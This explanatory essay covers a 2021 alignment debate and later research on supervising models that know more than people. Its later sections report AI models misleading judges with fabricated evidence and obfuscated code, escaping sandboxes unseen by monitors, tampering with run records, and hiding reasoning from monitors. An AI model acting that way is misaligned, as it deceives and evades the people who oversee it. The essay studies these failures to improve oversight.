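# MIRI researchers' 2021 comments on Ajeya Cotra's case for aligning narrowly superhuman models

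## What Cotra proposed and how the MIRI comments came about

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* that researchers need not wait for the systems they feared. They could practise on existing large models by picking tasks at which a model might do better than the people supervising it. Eleven people commented on drafts, two of whom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers had argued for years that alignment is hard and that failing at it would be fatal. Their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger published their comments on 5 March 2021. The comments were friendlier than Cotra expected, though Yudkowsky and Hubinger also set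 conditions, several of which later experiments have tested in some form.

### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

Cotra's running example is health advice. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, and the model had learned a lot about symptoms and remedies in the process. Cotra guessed that it was "smart enough" to give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. But GPT-3 did not reliably give that advice. It played what Cotra called "a strange improv game", continuing the prompt as some random internet user might. Because people on forums often write bad answers, a bad answer can be a very good continuation of the prompt.

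GPT-3 could do more than anyone could get it to do. Cotra asked how the people training it could get the best health advice it can give when they understand less about illness than it does, and how anyone would know that the advice was its best.

A narrowly superhuman model, in this sense, is one that could outperform some reference group of people at a particular task. How strong a claim this is depends on the group. Cotra compared GPT-3 with Reddit users, and her claim would have been much bolder if she had compared it with doctors.

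Millions of patients now ask chatbots for medical advice, as in Cotra's example. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team put 222 patient questions to four chatbots. They judged between 21.6% (Claude) and 43.2% (Llama) of each chatbot's answers problematic, and between 5% and 13% unsafe. Newer models have since replaced all four, and these figures compare the chatbots only with one another, so they don't show whether the models give better advice than Reddit. But they suggest that Cotra's example was still not trivial after four years of commercial effort.

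Cotra calls health advice a fuzzy task because no simple formula or automatic score captures what people want from it. By contrast, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, has a clear measure of success. It plays better than any human and probably makes moves that top players could not recognise as good, but DeepMind could still train it because a computer can check who won under the rules. That signal stays just as accurate however strong the program becomes.

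Alignment researchers would say that Go has no outer alignment problem. Outer alignment concerns whether the training signal rewards what people want, and in Go it clearly does. Inner alignment is the separate question of whether the trained model pursues what the signal rewards. A model could score well throughout training while pursuing something else that happened to earn the same score. Hubinger had helped set out this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The paper defines it specifically for "mesa-optimizers", trained models that have themselves become optimisers with their own objectives. If training never produces them, the inner alignment problem in the paper's sense does not arise.

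### The nearest precedent

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had already come close to what Cotra had in mind. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they trained GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts. Summarising is also a fuzzy task. The standard automatic score, ROUGE, counts overlapping words between a summary and a reference text, but tracks human judgement poorly.

The team, at OpenAI, therefore went through people. Paid labellers read a post and a pair of summaries and picked the better summary. From about 65,000 of these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that predicts which summary a labeller would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to push the summarising model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For a summary $y$ of a post $x$, the quantity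 that training maximised was

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score. The fraction compares how likely the model in training ($\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}$) is to write that summary with how likely the starting model ($\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$) was. The starting model had learned only to imitate summaries by Reddit users. The penalty grows as the new model drifts further from the starting model, and $\beta$ controls how strong the penalty is.

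When the researchers optimised increasingly hard against an early reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that labellers tended to like less. The reward model only approximated the labellers' preferences, and the training had led to summaries for which the approximation failed.

With moderate optimisation the method worked well. Labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit authors' own summaries 61% of the time, while a model ten times larger that had learned by imitation alone managed 43%. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters still won about 65% of the time after a correction for length. (The models had learned to write longer summaries, and labellers liked that.)

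So the model wrote better summaries than the people it had started out imitating, which makes it narrowly superhuman relative to them. Cotra's reservation was that it was not really better than the labellers at judging summaries. Anyone can read a short Reddit post and judge whether a summary is fair, and the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same limit and wrote that they were particularly interested in tasks where people cannot easily evaluate the output.

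### Sandwiching

To get past that limit, Cotra suggests sandwiching, a two-step process for testing whether people less capable than a model can, with help, supervise it as well as experts who are more capable than the model.

1. Pick a fuzzy task and put the model between two groups of people, one less capable than it at the task and one more capable.
2. Find a way to help the less capable group reproduce the judgements of the more capable group.

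In the coding version of the experiment, expert software engineers write solutions to simple programming puzzles and rate a model's attempts, and the researchers fine-tune the model (train it further) on that material. The result shows what the model can do under good supervision. The researchers then start over with supervisors who cannot code and may have no idea which of two short functions is right. The researchers have to devise a process that these supervisors can carry out, and the experiment succeeds if the resulting model performs as well as the engineers' model. Any shortfall measures how much the process still lacks.

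Cotra expected the help to combine four methods. Researchers could train other models to assist the supervisors, for instance by explaining technical terms or finding and summarising relevant papers. They could break a problem into pieces and divide it among many people. They could get the model to explain its work in simpler terms that connect to things the supervisors understand. And they could train the supervisors better and learn to separate their good judgements from noise and mistakes. For the non-coders, that might mean an assistant that explains each line of a function, and separate workers who each check one small claim about it. Cotra gave two further examples: people who know little economics or physics supervising long answers to questions in those subjects, and people who speak only English or only French supervising translation between the two.

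Cotra admitted that this is a perverse way to train anything commercially, since a company would just use the engineers. The exercise excludes them because a model may eventually outperform every available expert, leaving no one to fall back on. Cotra assumed that techniques that work while experts still outperform the model have a good chance of working once they no longer do. Yudkowsky thought this assumption needed a good deal of hedging.

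Other rules of thumb distinguished the proposal from ordinary product development. A project should start from an existing large model, preferably one with well over a billion parameters, and should not make the model bigger, so training GPT-4 would not count. It should need human feedback, because a task that a model can master without it is probably not fuzzy enough. The resulting model should also be useful for something. Cotra meant this last rule as a check on whether the researchers had chosen a hard enough problem, and did not expect them to finish a product.

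### How this was supposed to reduce risk

Cotra's general argument is that people get good at things by building prototypes. If many researchers work on supervising models that outdo them in some respect, they are more likely to meet the serious problems while models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Cotra mainly had in mind the treacherous turn, in which a model behaves helpfully during training because it has worked out that it is in training, then does harm once it is free to. Cotra conceded that the proposed projects were not designed to expose this, but hoped that milder versions would appear first, where researchers could study them. Yudkowsky agreed with the general argument, but added a remark about "how very far underwater we are".

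More specifically, Cotra described three ways in which the work could help:

- **Practical know-how.** If alignment ends up relying on human feedback, a lot may depend on dull details, such as which people do the judging, how much practice they get and how researchers combine their answers.
- **Better assistants before superintelligence arrives.** Models that do their best at fuzzy tasks could supply trustworthy forecasts, policy advice and research help, including help with alignment, at the time when people most need it.
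- **Finding or checking a long-term solution.** Experimenters could test ideas that theorists propose, or come across an approach that works given how models actually learn, even if it would fail under worst-case assumptions.

Cotra put between a third and three quarters of the value on the last of these. Hubinger doubted the value of the other two, know-how and good assistants, because they seemed fairly likely to come along anyway. Cotra replied that all three would probably come along anyway, and that the gain lay in having them sooner. Cotra's evidence was the summarisation work, which Paul Christiano had led out of concern about long-term risk. Cotra thought it reasonably likely that without Christiano nobody would have produced a comparable paper for another year or so, though it is hard to see how anyone could check this. Yudkowsky strongly agreed with the section of the draft arguing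 that commercial interest would not be enough to get this work done.

### The comments and what they changed

Yudkowsky and Hubinger wrote their comments as notes on the draft between 1 and 3 March 2021. Cotra replied to many of them, and the published exchange also includes interjections from Bensinger and from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher outside MIRI. Some notes run to several paragraphs, while one consists entirely of "Doomed, I tell you! Doomed!" The exchange contains arguments and warnings but no numerical forecasts.

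The comments also reflect the views of only two MIRI researchers, not an official MIRI position. Cotra wrote in her post that she was not sure what others at MIRI would think. Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, notes on the forum where the exchange appeared that his posts there reflect his personal views unless marked otherwise. Cotra was also speaking for herself. She opened her post by distinguishing her view from that of Open Philanthropy, which had not decided whether to prioritise such work and was not taking applications for it.

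Cotra changed the draft in quite a few places as a result. In the question about getting health advice from GPT-3, she removed the reference to training with human demonstrations or feedback and added the question of how anyone could tell that the model was doing its best. She had also written that Go posed no real alignment problem. Yudkowsky pointed out that an incorruptible score leaves inner alignment unsolved, so she inserted the word "outer" and added a caveat. Her long argument with Hubinger about whether to study honesty directly led her to add a section on why researchers should not simply test an existing long-term plan.

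Cotra also changed the description of MIRI's views. The draft had said that most researchers there probably considered this kind of work "very unpromising or net-harmful", and that MIRI regarded nearly all alignment research done elsewhere as close to useless. Yudkowsky replied that this did not seem especially fair. He wrote that every year or two he checked whether Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, had all the resources Olah could use, or reminded Open Philanthropy that he wished a billion dollars could be spent on that research. Cotra conceded the mistake and wrote a new summary, describing Yudkowsky's position as "cautious relative optimism" about something in this general area, compared with other alignment work outside MIRI. Cotra added that Yudkowsky would put more weight on understanding what happens inside the model, and that he had been reasonably positive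 about the summarisation paper. Yudkowsky endorsed the new summary.

Yudkowsky approved of the proposal relative to other things people were trying, and he thought poorly of the overall odds. But he was serious enough in his approval to write that if a proposal in this area looked as good as the summarisation work and Open Philanthropy was not picking it up, he would start emailing other funders, or possibly even have MIRI pay for it, although MIRI had far less money.

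Yudkowsky also had advice on how to ask for such proposals. By his estimate, only about one clever machine learning idea in twenty turns out to work well, which means that a funder who asks people to carry out its own idea will probably pay for a failure. He thought a good call for proposals would state the problem clearly enough for technical people to grasp, perhaps with one or two ideas labelled as examples, and leave the method open. It would also welcome applicants who wanted to restate the problem, provided they still tackled a key part of it. Cotra basically agreed and loosened the draft's wording.

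Open Philanthropy's request for alignment proposals, published in late 2021, largely fits this advice. In the part on human feedback, Cotra described the problem of judging actions too complex for people to understand, offered strategies only as possibilities, and was particularly interested in projects where non-experts evaluate expert work. Open Philanthropy made the grants in April 2022, and its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Samuel Bowman of New York University among the recipients for work on human feedback.

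## Looking inside the model or training it from outside

Yudkowsky's main complaint about the draft was that it tried to fix GPT-3 from outside. Nobody knew where in the network GPT-3's medical knowledge was stored, or how to make the network use that knowledge instead of the many other things it had learned to do. The best anyone could do was phrase a medical question as text that a good answer would naturally follow. Yudkowsky wrote that "we have no idea what the hell GPT-3 is thinking", and that if this is still true when AI systems reach superhuman abilities, everyone dies immediately.

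### The argument against the black box

Training a model from outside doesn't show what happens inside it. If raters score thousands of GPT-3's answers about illness, and training adjusts the network until the scores go up, the trainers know that raters like the new answers better. They still don't know whether the network now uses the medical information it contains or just produces the kind of advice raters like.

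Yudkowsky was more hopeful about approaches that started by looking for the knowledge inside the model. He would have preferred Cotra to ask for attempts to close the gap between what GPT-3 knows and what it says, by any method, rather than for ways to retrain it with a better signal. He had some praise for the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, which didn't look inside the model but at least found an efficient way to train it from outside. Hubinger agreed with the general point and called language model transparency the most valuable direction in standard machine learning research.

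Cotra wanted transparency too, but she associated the word with tools that do something like neuroscience on a network, and she doubted that these would scale. A researcher can label a piece of the network that responds to text about fever because they know what fever is. But a model that understands illness better than any doctor may use concepts that no doctor has, and nobody would know how to label those. Bensinger remarked that he and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, preferred to say "understandability" so as not to sound as if they meant ordinary transparency research.

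Cotra left the name and method of this work open. In a footnote to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, she asks whether it would look like Chris Olah's work or more like training models to answer questions about their own thinking. In the appendix, she suggests practising on AlphaGo Zero by building tools that let professional players learn new things about Go from the network. Hedge fund analysts might later use such tools to check whether a stock-picking model was choosing stocks as well as it could.

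Cotra has good reason to doubt that looking inside the model will scale, but the same doubt applies equally to training it from outside, because a rater who lacks a concept can't reward the model for using it well.

### Hubinger's worry about product engineering

Hubinger also thought that Cotra was asking people to build the wrong thing. In his view, getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would take a lot of medicine-specific work that taught people little about alignment. He would "much rather" have someone try to get truthful answers out of GPT-3. His goal was ascription universality, Paul Christiano's term for, roughly, an overseer knowing everything that the model knows. He thought researchers who worked on it directly could try many techniques quickly, while a team that had to produce something usable would get stuck fine-tuning for one task. He compared this to Go, where building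 a program in a general way teaches its makers far more about AI than filling it with Go-specific tricks.

Cotra replied that researchers should skip the work of turning a model into a product, since she used usefulness only as a check on difficulty. She also thought "honesty" was a bad slogan because it would draw people towards correcting errors that humans can already spot, when the interesting part was getting a model to do something better than people can. It would also leave out some good projects, such as having non-coders supervise a coding model, or training a model to write a good mystery story with feedback from people who write badly.

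Hubinger had not considered the point about slogans, and said it left him "more convinced" that Cotra's proposal was a good idea. He still suspected there was a better framing that would stress superhuman ability without sending people off to work on particular applications. He and Cotra agreed that the summarisation paper was a good example of what they wanted, and that Christiano's full goal was probably impossible but that people would learn a lot from pursuing it. Cotra had talked him out of one alternative but only partly persuaded him of her own proposal, and in his last substantive comment he still expected "a lot of useless product engineering".

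### What happened to the health advice

Training from outside closed much of the gap that Cotra described. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method from the summarisation paper to GPT-3 across many kinds of request. Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. The two models had the same pretraining, so most of what changed was how readily the model used what it had already learned.

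In OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), Arora and colleagues had 262 physicians write grading criteria for 5,000 health conversations and used another model to mark answers against those criteria. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%, GPT-4o 32% and o3, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, 60%. Physicians writing without AI help did worse than the models. Physicians who started from model answers could improve on those of OpenAI's September 2024 models, but not on those of its April 2025 models. The test probably understates physicians' ability, because they don't normally answer patients in the style of a chatbot, but Cotra had claimed only that GPT-3 might do better than Reddit, not better than physicians.

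These scores don't measure Cotra's gap directly, because they come from different models. Much of the rise may have come from greater ability, since o3 knows more and reasons better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The unsafe answers in the physician-led test of 2025 suggest that some of the gap remained.

Hubinger's fear looks half right. The models tested in *HealthBench* are general-purpose, and InstructGPT's training was not about medicine, so the big improvement didn't require a medical product. But measuring how good the advice had become took hundreds of doctors and tens of thousands of grading criteria.

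None of this answers Yudkowsky. When the graders know the right answer, a model that reports its best medical judgement will write much the same thing as a model that produces whatever graders approve of. Their answers will differ on questions where the graders are wrong or don't know, which are the questions people would want a superhuman adviser for.

### Finding the knowledge in the activations

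*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) was the first well-known attempt to do roughly what Yudkowsky wanted. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), is meant to get around Cotra's objection. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, so the researcher doesn't need to recognise the model's concepts or even know the answers.

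1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Feed both versions to the model and record its activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two would be the last word.
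4. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability $p$ that the statement is true.

Nobody tells the probe which statements are true. Training just makes the following quantity as small as possible over $n$ questions, where $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the "Yes" and "No" versions of question $i$:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\right)$$

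The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. A probe that answered 50% to everything would satisfy that, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards zero.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten datasets, a modest gain over the 67.2% from asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. A more interesting test put several wrongly answered questions before the real one, to lead the model to continue the pattern. The accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS on the same model did not fall. This suggested that the model still represented the correct answers when it gave wrong ones, and that CCS could detect them. But the wrongly answered questions did not mislead most of the other models, so there is little evidence for this.

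Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that CCS does not find knowledge at all. Their team included Rohin Shah, who had joined in the 2021 exchange. In their proof, $h$ is any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", and equals 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ has nothing to do with truth, but its two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so its loss is zero, the lowest possible.

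The proof shows only that such probes exist, and training might still tend to find the truthful one. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to chance (50%), and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word instead. In a more natural version, the prompt mentioned what a character, Alice, thought of the film, and the probes learned her opinion.

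Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar trouble separating what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would believe. Looking inside the network would then run into the same problem as Cotra's improv game.

Probes work better when they are trained on labelled answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers could usually still recover the correct answer, regardless of the model's output, but the best method was logistic regression, which learns from labelled examples. This is encouraging for catching a model's false answers where people can check some of them, but less so for learning things that nobody knows.

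### Training a model on its own labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much better results by leaving the activations alone. They ask the model to label a whole set of examples in a way that hangs together. For a labelled set $D$, with examples $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I(D)$$

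The sum is high when the model can easily predict each label from the others. For example, if the set already marks "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" as true, the model will find it easier to predict that "honesty is more harmless than lying" is also true, since both labels fit one idea of harmlessness. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I(D)$.

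The search starts from about eight random labels. At each step, it adds or revises one label and repairs any contradictions. It always keeps a change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that doesn't, mostly early in the search. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

| Task | CCS | Wen and colleagues | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
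| Judging answers about common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) |

The researchers at first thought the result was too good to be true, so they deleted the correct labels from their files and reran the experiment. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code.

They also tried a task at which the model is narrowly superhuman, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. With the method, the model reached about 80%, as good as training on the true answers, while prompting it with the annotators' labels did not bring out its full ability. This comes close to what Cotra asked for, which was a model that uses knowledge it already has to do better than the people who might have supervised it. Wen and colleagues then used a version of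 the method to help train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

The result counts partly for and partly against Yudkowsky's argument. He had asked whether anyone could find the medical knowledge in the model and get the model to apply it. Wen and colleagues got models to apply their knowledge without locating it. They used only the probabilities that the models assigned to possible labels, so their method revealed nothing new about the models' internals.

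The method also has a limit. When the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better, the labels were no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. This is hardly a fault, but it means the method brings out whatever concept is most natural to the model, which may not be the one people care about. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Methods that reward coherence succeed when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of whatever produced the data.

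In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built datasets to make that condition fail. One contained statements that were true or false and also leaned left or right politically. Most methods picked up the political leaning even when asked about the facts. Other datasets had very few malicious scripts among many safe ones, or mixed maths problems with political claims that have no correct answer, on which a good method should report low confidence. No technique did reliably well on any of these challenges, and combining techniques only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues tested a stand-in for the method of Wen and colleagues that needs less compute, so the original might do somewhat better. Still, health advice looks like a place where this could go wrong, because what most people online believe about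 a remedy may well be more prominent in a network than whether the remedy works.

### Warning lights

The argument about transparency mattered most to Yudkowsky and Hubinger because of the treacherous turn, where a model behaves well until it is free to do otherwise. Yudkowsky thought that some idea of what a system was thinking would at least give people "a couple of warning lights" before they went ahead anyway and died. He expected these warnings to fail eventually, once a model could hide both its thoughts and its intention to hide them. But he thought this takes more ability than fooling people through outward behaviour, so transparency tools would keep working for longer than judging a model by what it does.

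Hubinger hoped that researchers would use tools for looking inside a model to understand what training was doing and change it before deception arose. He did not want to rely on the tools to catch a deceptive model, because if a model is actively trying to trick them, he wrote, "we've already lost". Shah made a similar point about feedback, that an overseer who can see a model's reasoning can select for models that get the right answer for the right reason.

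Cotra liked the idea of improving training but preferred not to select models for looking good on the tools, because training that rewards a model for passing an inspection may produce one that passes but is no safer. Hubinger thought this risk was manageable because the process that adjusts a network's numbers isn't intelligent, so a good overseer can mostly avoid being fooled by it, whereas a deceptive model is much harder to guard against.

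Since then, many models have started to write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides a new kind of evidence. A monitor, often another model, can read this reasoning. It is still model output rather than a view of the model's internals, but it is the nearest thing to a warning light in wide use. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this monitoring a promising opportunity, but said that it misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

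On 2 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

A Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested managed problems of about 6 minutes. Models can now do a lot of thinking that no monitor can read. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

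AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor watched only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the many runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

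Models' written reasoning still reveals some of what they are doing. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, and their written reasoning stayed transparent when they did. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. This helps the evaluator, but it also means that the model knew about the inspection, and OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know that a monitor is watching. AISI considers monitoring still useful, especially where misbehaviour needs long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

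Training that penalises suspicious reasoning can leave the misbehaviour in place and teach the model to stop writing about it. So Cotra was right to worry about optimising against the tools, at least where the tool monitors written reasoning. Hubinger probably underestimated how easily an unintelligent training process can get past an overseer.

Yudkowsky still saw the same problem in 2025. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares describe modern AIs as grown rather than crafted. They say engineers understand the process that tunes a model's billions of numbers, but not how those numbers produce the model's behavior.

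## Whether people can supervise a model that could fool them

As long as nobody can reliably read a model's thoughts, people have to judge it mostly by its answers. Sandwiching, Cotra's plan to have non-experts supervise a model and experts check the result, tests how well people can do this. Yudkowsky thought it was a different project from getting GPT-3 to "cough up what it actually knows about health", and in some ways a much more ambitious one. GPT-3 already has medical knowledge from its training text, and the task is to extract it. In the coding version of sandwiching, many of the non-coders' ratings will be wrong, so Yudkowsky described the task as trying to make a system perform better than its training data, "in a certain sense".

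He considered part of that a capability problem, and saw no guarantee that solving it would make models easier to understand or steer. But he also thought it could lead to "a much more important alignment problem".

### The fooling question

Yudkowsky asked how anyone could run a system that is smarter than they are at finding inputs (whatever reaches the person, such as an answer, an argument or a piece of code) without it finding the ones that fool them. Suppose trainers reward GPT-3 whenever patients find its advice convincing. Training then becomes a search for convincing advice. Good advice is often convincing, but so is a confident paragraph with an invented statistic. If the invented statistic is easier to produce, the search will tend to find it, even if the model has no intention of deceiving anyone.

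Yudkowsky also proposed a test in which researchers would build a system that doesn't fool easily fooled people, in a domain where other people are harder to fool and can check the answers. The test works only while the model is too weak to fool the second group as well, and he named other limits too.

Cotra's experiment and Yudkowsky's use the same two groups of people but can lead to different conclusions. A chatbot that raises non-experts' accuracy from 50% to 75% has clearly helped them. But if it argues so well that they accept the remaining wrong answers with complete confidence, training on their judgements will reward more answers of that kind.

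Cotra replied that there was room for both projects. She had stressed making people less foolable because she found the problem "juicily concrete" and thought it would be easy to tell whether anyone had made progress.

### Keeping the experts out

The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a similar worry in a comment on Cotra's published post. Leaving inner alignment aside, he thought the most likely failure was a model that looks good to its supervisors without being good. He expected any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback to fail. He also expected such projects to produce the most impressive demos, because training would have shaped their models' outputs to impress people.

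He thought sandwiching was the most promising part of the post, provided that researchers kept the experts and their data completely out of training. Cotra agreed with this rule and said she should have emphasised it more. Without it, a model might do well only because the software engineers' ratings had leaked into its training.

Wentworth thought there was an 80% chance that, without major conceptual progress on outer alignment, the problem could not be solved in a way that carries over between domains. Cotra did not expect it to stay unsolved by default, because little effort had gone into it and nobody yet knew how hard it was. Wentworth replied that people had faced very similar problems for centuries. He gave the example of a business owner who knows what they want but relies on a lawyer for the law. Because the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants, he expected the two to write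 a worse contract than an owner who was also an expert in law.

Another reader objected that sandwiching makes no sense for moral questions. If crowd workers and experts disagree about abortion, neither group is necessarily mistaken, so a model doesn't succeed by reproducing the experts' views. This objection seems right, and it limits sandwiching to questions on which one group knows better.

### Help from a chatbot

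*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first sandwiching experiment, which was run at Anthropic. The researchers hired ten people, five for each of two multiple-choice tests. MMLU's questions come largely from practice exams, ranging from high school to professional level. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, and the researchers allowed only five minutes per question, too little to read a story properly. Each participant answered 100 questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, then a different 100 without it.

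| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates, untimed for QuALITY) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and model together beat either alone by a wide margin but still fell short of the experts. Participants developed tactics as they went. On QuALITY, they asked the assistant for a quotation containing the answer, then searched the story for it. On MMLU, they asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the chat between questions so that the assistant couldn't simply stay consistent with its earlier answers.

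The study left out much of Cotra's recipe. Nobody trained or altered the model, since participants could only talk to it, and the researchers used existing answer keys in place of experts. Although no expert data went into the model, the researchers showed participants the right answer after every question, which let them learn which tactics worked. People supervising a system that knows more than anyone would not have this feedback.

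Bowman and colleagues also dropped one participant from each group. Without help, these two had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, far above the model. Dropping them is defensible because sandwiching needs people who know less than the model, but it makes cases where help doesn't improve scores harder to see.

The experiment tests whether an assistant can help people judge answers. The assistant made many mistakes, but nobody had trained it to convince the participants of wrong answers. Even so, they sometimes believed false claims that sounded plausible. When their combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right only 88% of the time on QuALITY and 81% on MMLU.

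### Training a model against its judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, addressed Yudkowsky's question much more directly. They used ordinary RLHF to train two models with about 7 billion parameters, one for QuALITY questions and one for programming problems, without telling either model to mislead anyone.

For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of answers to QuALITY questions, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' replies. For programming, they rewarded each program for passing its two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that human judges mostly rely on a few simple tests of their own.

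Then 35 people with reading and writing experience judged the QuALITY answers. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the story. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
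|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward from judgements of the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely rose in any of the three cases, but the judges liked the outputs more and got worse at judging them. In the first case, their accuracy was worse than chance. The judges weren't being lazy, since those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests.

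The models had learned specific ways to get wrong answers past the judges. Before RLHF, the QuALITY model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer, for example by arguing first for one option and then for the other. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its made-up evidence was more believable. The programming model learned to write tangled code that the judges found hard to read, so they relied on running tests, which the wrong programs passed. In one example, a program passed every test the judges wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before RLHF, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the judges' first test.

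When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models did get better at the tasks and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. A probe that reads a model's activations did little better than chance at detecting the problem, though a similar probe had detected deliberately planted sabotage almost perfectly in earlier work.

This experiment tested whether the judges could resist being fooled, and they failed. It carried out half of what Yudkowsky proposed. Rushed judges served as the easily fooled group, and their judgments were checked against the work of people without time limits, who had settled the QuALITY answers and written the full sets of programming tests. But the experiment included no method for protecting the rushed judges. Small models and short time limits may make the effect look bigger than it would be with careful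 experts, though Wen and colleagues point out that companies often collect feedback from untrained people who spend about a minute on it.

### Debate

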